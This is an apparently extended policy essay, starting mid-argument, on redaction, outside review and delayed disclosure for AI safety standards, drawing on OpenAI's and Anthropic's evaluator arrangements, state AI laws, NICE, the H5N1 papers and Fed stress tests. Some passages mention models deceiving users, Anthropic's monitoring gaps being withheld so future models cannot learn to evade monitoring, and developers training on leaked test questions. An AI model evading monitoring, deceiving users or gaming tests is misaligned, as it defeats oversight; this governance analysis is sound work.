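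The second exception is more serious. OpenAI said these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and Transluce will have at least one internal-only model to test. If Transluce found that this model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but not the public. The risk of revealing an unannounced product would justify delaying public disclosure, but not prohibiting it altogether.

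Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish things that only OpenAI's employees know. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

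Developers also want time to repair a fault before anyone reads about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this is one of the principles OpenAI set out in September. A short, fixed delay is reasonable for a security-sensitive detail, but not for a general conclusion that helps no attacker, such as that a test is too easy.

OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report about the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays this part of the Reuters story. The researchers said that the main conclusions survived. But tone and emphasis are most of what a busy reader takes from a long report, and none of the four grounds for secrecy covers changes to them. A developer should be able to correct facts and request specific removals, but should not edit the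 rest.

### Disagreement and refusal

An outside reviewer who isn't allowed to disagree in public is only advising the company. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report shows how public disagreement can work. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of sabotaging the company's work or safeguards in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR read a fuller version of the report than the public received and published its own review alongside it, accepting the overall conclusion but criticising some of the arguments. Readers could therefore see that a named reviewer with access to the removed passages had read the report critically.

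In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, and added a requirement for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. Experts without major conflicts of interest receive an unredacted or minimally redacted copy and review it publicly. The weaknesses are that Anthropic appoints the experts, set the circumstances that trigger a review, and can rewrite the policy.

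Under the OpenAI agreement, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but nobody outside OpenAI and its parent foundation hears the appeal. Transluce's stronger protection is that it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A company may be more reluctant to refuse a request if the refusal will be published than if it will lead only to a private complaint to its own board.

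More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies, RBC-Ukraine reports. A company could retaliate just by not inviting an evaluator back. A standard-setting body can reduce this risk by appointing reviewers for a fixed term, paying them in advance and excluding anyone with a stake in the result from decisions on reappointment.

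Every reviewer should be free to publish a one-page statement that nobody else may edit, whatever else the contract keeps secret. In it, the reviewer should say what kinds of material they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, whether they agree with the conclusion, and whether the redactions would mislead an ordinary reader. None of this requires revealing secret details. If a reviewer writes only that they think the pass mark is too lenient for reasons in a secret annex, readers can't judge those reasons, but they know to ask the panel about them.

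### From a company's claims to a draft standard

In all these AI arrangements, outsiders check what one company says about its own models. Reviewing a draft standard is a different job, so the contracts can't be copied without changes.

Reviewers of a company's claim ask whether the evidence supports it, but reviewers of a draft standard also have to ask whether the rule is right. For example, the evidence might confirm a developer's claim that its filter stops 95 per cent of attacks, but reviewers of a standard would still have to ask whether 95 per cent is enough. Technical expertise doesn't settle that question, so the group needs someone whose job is to ask it on the public's behalf.

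The secrets also have several owners. In the invented case, documents 6, 7 and 8 contain material from competing developers. If each developer could veto reviewers, hardly anyone would be left. A reviewer who had read every developer's safeguard settings would know a very valuable set of secrets, so it is safer to divide the files among reviewers.

Reviewers may later want to work under the standard. A laboratory that has read the held-out test could sell its knowledge to developers or do better than rival verifiers. Anyone who reads the questions should agree not to advise developers on that test until the verifier retires it.

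A panel setting a standard can also wait longer for its reviewers, perhaps a month, while a developer with a launch date may allow a week. The panel usually should wait, because a mistake in a standard affects every model judged by it, not just the one model covered by a review.

### How many reviewers

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that errors will be found, but also that the material will leak. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular error and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the material, deliberately or by accident. If all these chances are independent, the probability that all *n* reviewers miss the error is 0.8ⁿ, and the probability that none of them leaks is 0.99ⁿ. Five reviewers would therefore have a 67 per cent chance of finding the error and a 5 per cent chance of leaking the material. With twenty reviewers, these chances rise to 99 per cent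 and 18 per cent.

The first few reviewers are the most valuable, and eventually each additional one raises the chance of a leak more than the chance of finding the error. A sixth reviewer raises the chance of finding the error by nearly 7 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 1. A twenty-first raises the chance of finding the error by only 0.2 points and the chance of a leak by 0.8.

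The number of reviewers should depend on how much harm a leak would do. If a leak would do as much harm as missing the error, the panel should have fifteen reviewers. If it would do ten times as much, the panel should have four. If it would do more than twenty times as much, even one reviewer does more expected harm than good. A leaked method for making a pathogen might lead to deaths, while leaked harmless test questions would set the verifier back a few months, so fewer people should see the method than the questions.

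The calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, but people from one circle don't, because they studied under the same professors, read the same papers and learned to test models in the same way. Suppose everyone in the circle misses the same half of all errors, and each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of finding any other error. Each reviewer still finds 20 per cent of errors overall, so none looks worse individually. The last column of the table shows the effect on the group.

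| Reviewers | Chance of a leak | Chance of finding the error, if independent | Chance of finding the error, if from one circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 18% | 99% | 50% |

Going from five reviewers to twenty now adds 4 percentage points to the chance of finding the error and 13 to the chance of a leak. Changing who the reviewers are is much better. If the panel keeps four members of the circle and replaces the fifth with an outsider who has a 20 per cent chance of finding any error, including those in the blind spot, the panel's chance of finding the error rises from 46 to 55 per cent, and the risk of a leak stays the same.

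The smart-card flaw suggests that shared blind spots are a real problem. If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching it, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about one in 56 million. The flaw may have been so hard to find that the real chance of catching it was far below 20 per cent, and later evaluations may have relied on earlier ones. Either way, the 80 certificates gave much less assurance than one would expect from so many.

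*Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose. This overlap isn't sinister, since few people can do AI safety evaluations. But a panel with one reviewer from each of the three would probably provide fewer than three independent opinions.

Leaks aren't independent. If all the reviewers use the same file server, one break-in exposes everything, so the number of reviewers hardly matters. The material should stay on machines that the verifier controls, with a record of who opened each file.

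### Five reviewers for the invented panel

The invented verifier could show each of five outsiders only part of the secret material. The government department that plans to require the standard would appoint and pay them, since it will rely on the result.

| Reviewer | Nominated by | Secret material |
|---|---|---|
| Two biologists with no ties to developers | A national academy of sciences | Threat description, expert reviews, dangerous test questions and answers |
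| A specialist in designing examinations | The department | All test questions and answers, trial results without names |
| A security engineer from banking | The department | Safeguard settings, results for named models, developers' confidential comments |
| A retired accident investigator | The public-health charities | Every draft, and the full record of the closed discussion of the pass mark |

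Only three people see the dangerous questions, so the chance of a leak from this group is about 3 per cent. The accident investigator doesn't need to understand biology, because the job is to follow each change from one draft to the next and ask who wanted it, as the investigators did at the NRC. When this requires reading a technical file, one of the other four can do it.

A developer has a week to object to a nominee in writing, on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and the department decides. The reviewers have a month to read. The verifier and the developers then have ten working days to correct factual errors and request specific redactions, but they can't request redactions to the one-page statements.

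If a developer refuses to show the engineer its safeguard settings, the verifier should publish the refusal, and the panel should give no weight to any claim that depends on those settings. Because the developer might be hiding evidence that its safeguards are weak, the panel should also adopt the stricter rule when a refusal leaves it unsure between two, so that no developer can get an easier standard by withholding information.

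## Publishing reasons with parts removed

The verifier's outside reviewers will tell the public whether they agree with the standard. Readers also need the panel's own reasons, some of which rest on documents the panel has decided to withhold. Bodies in this position tend to write an internal explanation, let anyone with a secret to protect black out parts of it, and publish the rest, which often explains very little. It is better to write the public version first, so that it makes sense on its own, and put the withheld details in a numbered annex.

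### What a rationale should contain

A reader of the public version should be able to explain why the panel chose its pass mark over the next-best option. The rationale therefore has to state the decision first, then the serious alternatives and why the panel rejected them. Panels often leave out the alternatives, even though they are seldom secret. Disclosing that the panel considered a pass mark of 40, for example, would help critics question its choice without giving attackers useful information.

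Next, the panel should say which of its claims rest on trials of models, which on experiments with people, which on expert opinion and which on a developer's word. Readers can then give less weight to a pass mark that rests on the judgement of two scientists and no experiment, without seeing what the scientists wrote.

Dissenters should write their own paragraph and approve any cuts to it, because a majority that summarises the dissent will probably pick the weakest version of it.

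The last part is the redaction log, a public list of the kind of material the panel removed at each place and the grounds for removing it. American agencies have to produce something similar when someone sues them for withheld records. The log should also record how much text is missing and who asked for its removal.

Wherever it is safe, a summary should replace the missing passage. Many summaries are useless because they could stay the same even if the secret evidence had pointed the other way. For example, "The panel considered expert advice on laboratory work" would be true whether the experts supported the pass mark or thought it reckless. A more useful summary would state their conclusion, such as "Both experts thought the pass mark too lenient."

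### What the laws require

Several new laws let AI companies remove material from documents they must publish. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's duty to publish a framework starts a year later. SB 813, the California law on private verifiers, also has a redaction clause, in section 8898.3. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

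| Rule | Who decides what to remove | Permitted grounds | What the public version must say about it | Who outside sees the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Its trade secrets or cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with other laws | The character of each redaction and the justification, as far as the need for secrecy allows | Nobody, as a matter of course; the developer keeps it for five years |
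| SB 813, section 8898.3 (California) | The verifier, for its own annual report | As SB 53, but the trade secrets and cybersecurity can be anyone's | As SB 53 | Nobody, as a matter of course; the verifier keeps it for five years |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | From 2028, an auditor whom the developer hires |
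| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Keeping safeguards effective; protecting sensitive commercial information | Nothing specific | The EU's AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |

The California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) allows a developer to make only redactions that are "necessary" for one of the listed purposes. This standard is strict, but the developer decides which redactions meet it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and could argue that a document full of unnecessary redactions doesn't comply. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer might break it by redacting the alarming parts of a paragraph and leaving only the reassuring ones. But the Attorney General doesn't routinely receive the unredacted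 originals, so has little reason to suspect any particular redaction. The five-year retention rule at least preserves the evidence if a suspicion arises.

Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law, so the public gets neither a redacted version nor a log of redactions.

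Section 8898.3 of SB 813 matters most for standards, because it covers a verifier's summaries of its own standards and methods. The text on GovBuddy lets a verifier redact the documents it "provides" under the section to a state agency and the legislature. Read literally, this means the officials who supervise a verifier may receive its annual report with parts missing. The clause doesn't cover the verifier's original application, so the agency could insist on seeing the full methods then. Because the annual report contains only summaries, a verifier should find it about as hard as xAI did to show that they reveal a trade secret. Nobody has used the clause yet. The agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for designating verifiers, and a verifier's first report comes at least 12 months after its designation, according to Mondaq.

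New York started with a stronger rule and dropped it. The law the governor first signed gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols and required an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 she signed amendments she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains neither provision. It lets a new state office consider further reporting rules, including one that would make developers send the office their frameworks, which could restore part of what the amendment removed.

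Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may make the auditor read it on the premises and forbid note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor arguably has to check whether each redaction was necessary, which would be an improvement on California. But the developer then publishes the auditor's report with its own redactions, and state officials receive the redacted copy too. An auditor who thinks a redaction is unjustified should put that finding in a sentence that contains no secrets, so the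 developer has no ground for removing it.

The EU's arrangement is nearly the reverse of California's. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer gives the AI Office its full report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. It has to publish a summary only so far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove "sensitive commercial information", which could cover much more than trade secrets, and doesn't have to tell readers what it removed. The AI Office could compare the two versions, but the Code doesn't require it to. A standard-setting body would do well to adopt both California's log and the EU's requirement that the regulator receive the full report.

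### What developers removed in 2026

Nobody has published a count of the redactions in documents issued under SB 53. A simple count could mislead, because a company that publishes a three-page summary has almost nothing to redact. Much of the visible evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports under its own safety policy and marks where it has removed text. SB 53 requires companies to explain redactions only in documents they publish to comply with that law, so the requirement covers these reports only if Anthropic also uses them to comply.

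In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 gave two reasons for removing text. Some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason is looser than the definition of a trade secret, but it still requires someone to weigh the public's interest. Anthropic also committed to asking every reviewer with access to the missing text whether the redactions were appropriate, and METR discussed them in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

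A broader report that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, was less informative in one place. Its contents page lists section 7.7 only as "[Appendix redacted]". With no title, and with the next section beginning on the same page, a reader can't tell from the contents what the appendix was about or how long it was. In Pozen's terms this is a fairly deep secret. A general title would probably have been harmless. Other cuts were smaller. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages missing from the public version of the section it reviewed.

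The August 2026 report contains a good redaction and a disputed one. In the good one, Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring didn't reach all use of its models as agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model trained on those details might learn how to evade monitoring, so withholding them protects against the model as well as human attackers. The public summary also passes the test above, because it would have read differently if the monitoring had been complete.

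The disputed redaction removed a whole incident. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review part of the report, and published the review. It described the incident as among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and argued that the company could have printed an abstracted account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and this one took 24 minutes, but its criticism is useful because it is specific enough for a human reviewer to check. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not done so.

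### Drug appraisals in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has much longer experience of explaining decisions based on secret numbers. It advises England's National Health Service on whether to pay for a drug. Manufacturers often offer the health service a discount on condition that it stays secret, because other countries would otherwise ask for the same price. NICE's committees therefore hear most of the evidence in public, then discuss the confidential figures and make their decision in private. NICE publishes the committees' papers with the confidential parts blacked out, along with a document that explains the decision.

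The explanations typically cover the clinical evidence, the points on which the company and NICE's independent assessors disagreed, and the assumptions the committee preferred. Where the exact result is confidential, NICE can still state whether the drug's cost falls within the range it normally accepts, which for many years was £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. A reader can therefore follow the argument without knowing the drug's price.

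NICE has to withhold more than the price, because a reader can often calculate a withheld number from the published ones. Suppose a drug gives patients an extra half-year of healthy life at £28,000 per healthy year, so the total extra cost is £14,000. If the papers show £2,000 of extra hospital costs, the drug itself must cost £12,000. Anyone who knows the list price is £20,000 can then work out that the secret discount is 40 per cent. To prevent this, a careful body also removes one of the other figures or gives it as a range.

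*NICE, in Confidence* (2019), by Ash Bullement and colleagues, found that redaction was inconsistent between NICE's appraisals. Leeza Osipenko's audit of appraisals from 1999 to 2019 showed that companies had also withheld clinical evidence. This is harder to defend than hiding a price, because doctors and patients need trial results whatever the health service paid for the drug.

Companies and researchers wanted some trial results redacted because they feared that a medical journal would reject a trial if NICE had already published its results. The main international group of journal editors has since made clear that results in such an assessment don't count as prior publication. In 2023 NICE and similar organisations in Canada and the United States jointly stated that plans to publish in a journal no longer justified redacting clinical data. This reason for secrecy had depended largely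 on an objection that journal editors turned out not to have, so a standards panel should check with the third party when a developer claims that a partner, insurer or publisher would object to disclosure.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread from person to person. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

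The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would meanwhile find a way to give the full text to people with a legitimate need for it, such as laboratories watching for dangerous mutations in countries where the virus was circulating.

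Nobody found a workable system for sharing the full H5N1 papers with only selected scientists. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and then stop them from passing the papers on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made it harder still for the US government to hold the text and share it selectively. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Redaction also came rather late, since Fouchier had presented his results at a conference the previous September and other scientists had read the manuscripts.

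In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The lack of a way to share the full text was one reason. Fouchier's revision also made clearer that ferrets infected through the air hadn't died, and members had heard more about how the findings might help surveillance. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to officials that they had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. The board published its vote, so outsiders knew that a third of its members still thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to print in full.

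The board's first recommendation assumed a system for granting access that didn't exist. A standards panel can avoid this by settling, before it removes anything, who may apply for the full text, who decides and how quickly. In the invented case, the applicants would include developers that adopt the standard later, rival verifiers and foreign governments that want to run the same test. If the panel can't find a safe way to give them what they need, it should count that against secrecy when it compares H and v.

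### One paragraph in three versions

The paragraph below outlines in full the invented panel's explanation of its pass mark. A model that scores at or above the mark needs the full safeguards. Letters replace the names of models and laboratory steps.

> The panel voted 7 to 2 to set the pass mark at 45 per cent. Staff had proposed 40, and one developer's engineer had asked for 60. In the trial, models P, Q, R, S and T scored 22, 31, 41, 52 and 58 per cent. The two biosecurity scientists judged that S and T gave reliable help with steps A and B, where untrained people usually fail, and that P and Q did not. Nobody has tested this judgement in an experiment with people. Developer Y objected to 40 because its unreleased model U had scored 43 and would have needed the full safeguards. The two scientists voted against 45 because R had given useful help with step C, which the test does not cover.

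If everyone with an objection could black out whole phrases, the public might get this:

> The panel set the pass mark at 45 per cent. Staff had proposed [redacted]. In the trial, [redacted]. The two biosecurity scientists judged that [redacted]. [Redacted] objected to [redacted] because [redacted]. The panel voted [redacted] for 45. [Redacted.]

A reader learns that there was an objection, but not that a developer made it or that the panel's own scientists voted against the result. A well-redacted version would keep both facts:

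> The panel voted 7 to 2 to set the pass mark at 45 per cent. Staff had proposed 40, and one developer's engineer had asked for 60. In the trial, five models [1] scored 22, 31, 41, 52 and 58 per cent. The two biosecurity scientists judged that the top two gave reliable help with two laboratory steps [2] where untrained people usually fail, and that the bottom two did not. Nobody has tested this in an experiment with people. A developer with an engineer on the panel [3] objected to 40 because an unreleased model would have needed the full safeguards. The scientists voted against 45 because the model that scored 41 had given useful help with a third step [4], which the test does not cover.

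The numbers refer to the redaction log.

| No. | What the panel removed | Ground | Who asked | What readers get instead | When the panel looks again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The names of five models | Security-sensitive detail | Two developers | The scores | When the developers have fixed or withdrawn the models |
| 2 | The names of two laboratory steps | Information hazard | The biosecurity scientists | Why the steps matter | At the next revision of the standard |
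| 3 | A developer's name; its unreleased model's name and score | Trade secret | The developer | The developer's argument | When the developer releases the model |
| 4 | The name of one laboratory step | Information hazard | The biosecurity scientists | The gap in the test | At the next revision of the standard |

The third version leaves out only a few names and one score, and it is much less comfortable for the verifier. Anyone can see that the pass mark ended up above the staff's proposal after a developer complained, and that the two members who know most about biology opposed it. If there is a good explanation, the panel should add it. Only the developer's identity and the details of its model have any claim to protection as trade secrets, so the panel should not remove the whole sentence about the complaint, though it will be tempted to.

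Readers can also work out roughly what score the panel removed. The unreleased model would have needed safeguards at 40 but apparently not at 45, so its score lies between them. This helps a rival very little, and the panel can reasonably accept it. But it should make that choice deliberately, as NICE has to when it decides which figures to print beside a secret price.

The published file can also reveal secrets. In January 2021 the European Commission published a redacted copy of its vaccine contract with AstraZeneca, and readers recovered some of the hidden text from the document's bookmarks. The verifier should delete the secret words before making the public file, rather than cover them with black boxes, and replace them with markers that are all the same length so that nobody can guess a name from the size of the gap. It should then pay someone technically capable, who has never seen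 the original, to spend a day trying to recover the missing text from the file.

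## Setting a date for later disclosure

The last column of the hypothetical panel's redaction log lists when the panel will review each redaction. For the laboratory steps, this is "the next revision of the standard", a promise that is easy to break because nobody outside the panel can force a revision. Delayed disclosure, a commitment to release withheld material on a set date or after a set event, is firmer.

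A fixed disclosure date suits material that becomes less sensitive gradually, such as a record of people thinking aloud. The Federal Reserve, for example, releases transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after five years. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, so a missed one is hard to hide. Material that is secret for a specific reason is better released when an event removes that reason, such as the developer fixing the flaw, the verifier retiring the test, or somebody else publishing the knowledge. An event fits the period of harm more closely than a date does, but the person who decides whether it has happened may be the one who wants the secrecy. A developer could leave a flaw half fixed for years, so most events need a latest disclosure date as well.

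### Software flaws, auditors and pipelines

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker repairs the flaw in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days for users to install the repair. If the maker doesn't repair it in time, the team publishes the details anyway.

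Without a deadline, makers have little reason to fix flaws that customers don't know about, and some used to leave them alone for months or years. Meanwhile an attacker might find the same flaw, and users couldn't protect themselves. Ninety days is long enough to write and test most repairs, but short enough that the maker has to start promptly. By Google's count, makers met the deadline for about 96 per cent of the flaws the team reported in its first five years. Since 2025 the team has also announced, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the 90 days end. The public therefore knows early on that details are being withheld, and a standard-setting body could easily make the same kind of announcement.

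The deadline is harder to apply to AI because a full repair may not exist. Retraining a model may only make an attack less reliable, and the developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. The body should therefore say in advance what counts as fixed, for example that the attack works less than once in a hundred attempts. If the developer misses the final deadline, the body can disclose that the model fails without publishing the attack method.

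The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), uses publication as a threat. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and publishes the mistakes it finds in particular audits. It keeps its criticism of a firm's quality control, the system meant to prevent such mistakes, private for twelve months. By law, the PCAOB can publish that criticism only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems to its satisfaction by then.

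The threat seems real. Albert Nagy, an accounting researcher, found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the regulator published this kind of criticism. That is evidence that clients care about publication, but it doesn't establish that the threat improves audits. The delay can also last longer than the twelve months. The PCAOB criticised Deloitte's quality control in a report of May 2008 and published the criticism in October 2011. If a firm fixes the problem, the public never learns what it was. That may be a fair arrangement for a company's internal procedures, but it would be a bad one for the reasons behind a standard, which people need even when nobody has done anything wrong.

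Sometimes a body can release a rule early by rewriting it. After criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a directive that July ordering pipeline companies to take specific measures against hackers. Only people who needed to know its contents were allowed to see it. Companies complained that the measures were too rigid, and in July 2022 the TSA issued a new version, published in full, that stated the required results and let each company propose how to achieve them. Hackers were still a threat, but they could learn much less about any company's defences from the new text.

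### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve had a harder problem, because the banks it tests could use the secret part of the test to get better results. Its experience is the closest precedent for disclosing a secret AI test on grounds of fairness.

Each year the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. It feeds a scenario and each bank's data into 21 linked models, which project the bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold. The models are in effect a scoring rule with legal force, but for years the banks couldn't read them in full.

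The Fed gave its reasons in a Federal Register notice (2019). If banks knew the models, they could rearrange their business to improve their results without becoming any safer. If they all bought the assets that did well in the models, a fall in the price of those assets would hurt every bank at once. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and then they would all miss the same risks.

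The Fed compromised by publishing some of its models' equations, the main variables, predicted losses for groups of loans, and portfolios of made-up loans with the losses the models predicted for them. These portfolios worked like sample exam questions with answers. The Fed refused to give the banks extra detail privately, because it doesn't tell banks anything about the test that it doesn't also tell the public. An AI verifier with developers on its panel would benefit from adopting that rule. One commenter suggested a form of delayed disclosure, releasing the models from previous years' tests, but the Fed kept those secret too. It may have worried that last year's models would be a good guide to this year's.

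The banks eventually went to court. On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve promised in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) to seek public comment on making its stress tests more transparent, but five trade groups sued the next day. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which one of the plaintiffs publishes, they claimed that the tests violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. In their complaint, quoted by Banking Dive, they called the models "adopted in secret" and the resulting requirements "vacillating and unexplained". They wanted the tests' design opened to comment but did not ask the court to abolish the tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024).

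The banks made the same complaint as the subjects in Fuller's story about the king's secret code. The complaint is stronger here than it would be against a voluntary AI standard, because the banks had no choice about being tested.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve put its bank stress test models online, including their equations, variables and coefficients (the numbers that set how much each variable matters). *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed taking comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Fed would answer substantive comments on a model change before making it. It expected this to increase confidence that the tests are fair, produce better models and help banks plan. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the old system lacked "any meaningful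 appeals process", as quoted in American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

Michael Barr, another Fed governor, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, or buy protection just for the test period that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He also expected banks to object to the parts of a model that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that were too generous. And because every material change would need a round of comments, the models would go out of date.

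Barr also pointed out that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its model of bank income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the income model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

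An older case partly supports the worry about outdated models. The agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, used a fully public stress test, and both companies collapsed in 2008. In a 2015 study of the failure, the economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen put much of the blame on the agency for not updating its model as the mortgage market changed, and they found its house-price scenario too mild. The agency could have made both mistakes with a secret model, but having to consult on each change gave it a reason to leave the model alone.

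Barr's best point is that the Fed published the models together with the proposal to publish them. If the Fed had concluded from the comments that secrecy was better, it would have been too late, because, as Barr put it, there was no way to "un-disclose" the models until they had changed materially. A body that is unsure whether to make a test public should describe what it might release and ask for comments before releasing it.

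In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the existing capital requirements until 2027 so it could base new ones on models revised after public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the delay the stagnation that opening the models would cause. A single delay during the changeover is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but it left banks with requirements based on old data.

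The Fed approved the final rules by 6 votes to 1 on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules were much like the proposals, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results. It expects the package to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and only the worse result will count, which should make it harder to tune a portfolio to the test.

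The trade groups told the court on December 3 that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The court therefore won't decide whether the law required the Fed to open the models. No one knows yet whether Barr is right about gaming, since the first test with the final models is due in 2027.

The fairness argument applies to the scoring rule of an AI standard, which has to be public anyway, but it is weaker for the test questions. To exploit a published stress-test model, a bank has to rearrange billions of dollars of assets, while a developer that obtained 400 test questions could cheaply train a model on them. An AI verifier can therefore wait until it retires the questions to release them. The Fed had no date for releasing anything, so a lawsuit largely determined the timing. Bowman regretted that the Fed had acted "only after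 a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

### Working out a date

If the added harm from publishing a passage, H, fades, the panel can estimate when it will fall to the value of outside scrutiny, v. Suppose H halves every T months. After t months the remaining harm is H × 2^(−t/T). Setting this equal to v and solving for t gives the release date:

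t = T × log₂(H/v)

If the harm starts at eight times the value of scrutiny, it has to halve three times to equal it. If T is 4 months, the panel should release the passage after 12 months. The table gives the wait in months for other invented values.

| H/v at the start | T = 2 months | T = 4 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 32 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

The date is much less sensitive to mistakes about H and v than to mistakes about T. If the panel overestimates the harm fourfold, it releases the passage two halvings late, which is 8 months when T is 4 months. A fourfold error in T makes the whole wait wrong by a factor of four. A panel with a day for these estimates should spend most of it on T, for example by checking how quickly similar details from earlier models lost their value to attackers.

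One possible clue to T is how quickly open models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and estimated an average of about three months in October 2025. This lag shouldn't be used as the half-life T, because it indicates when an ability will become freely available and doesn't measure how much harm remains in a particular secret. If a secret stops mattering once open models catch up, its harm falls all at once, and the panel should release it after that happens.

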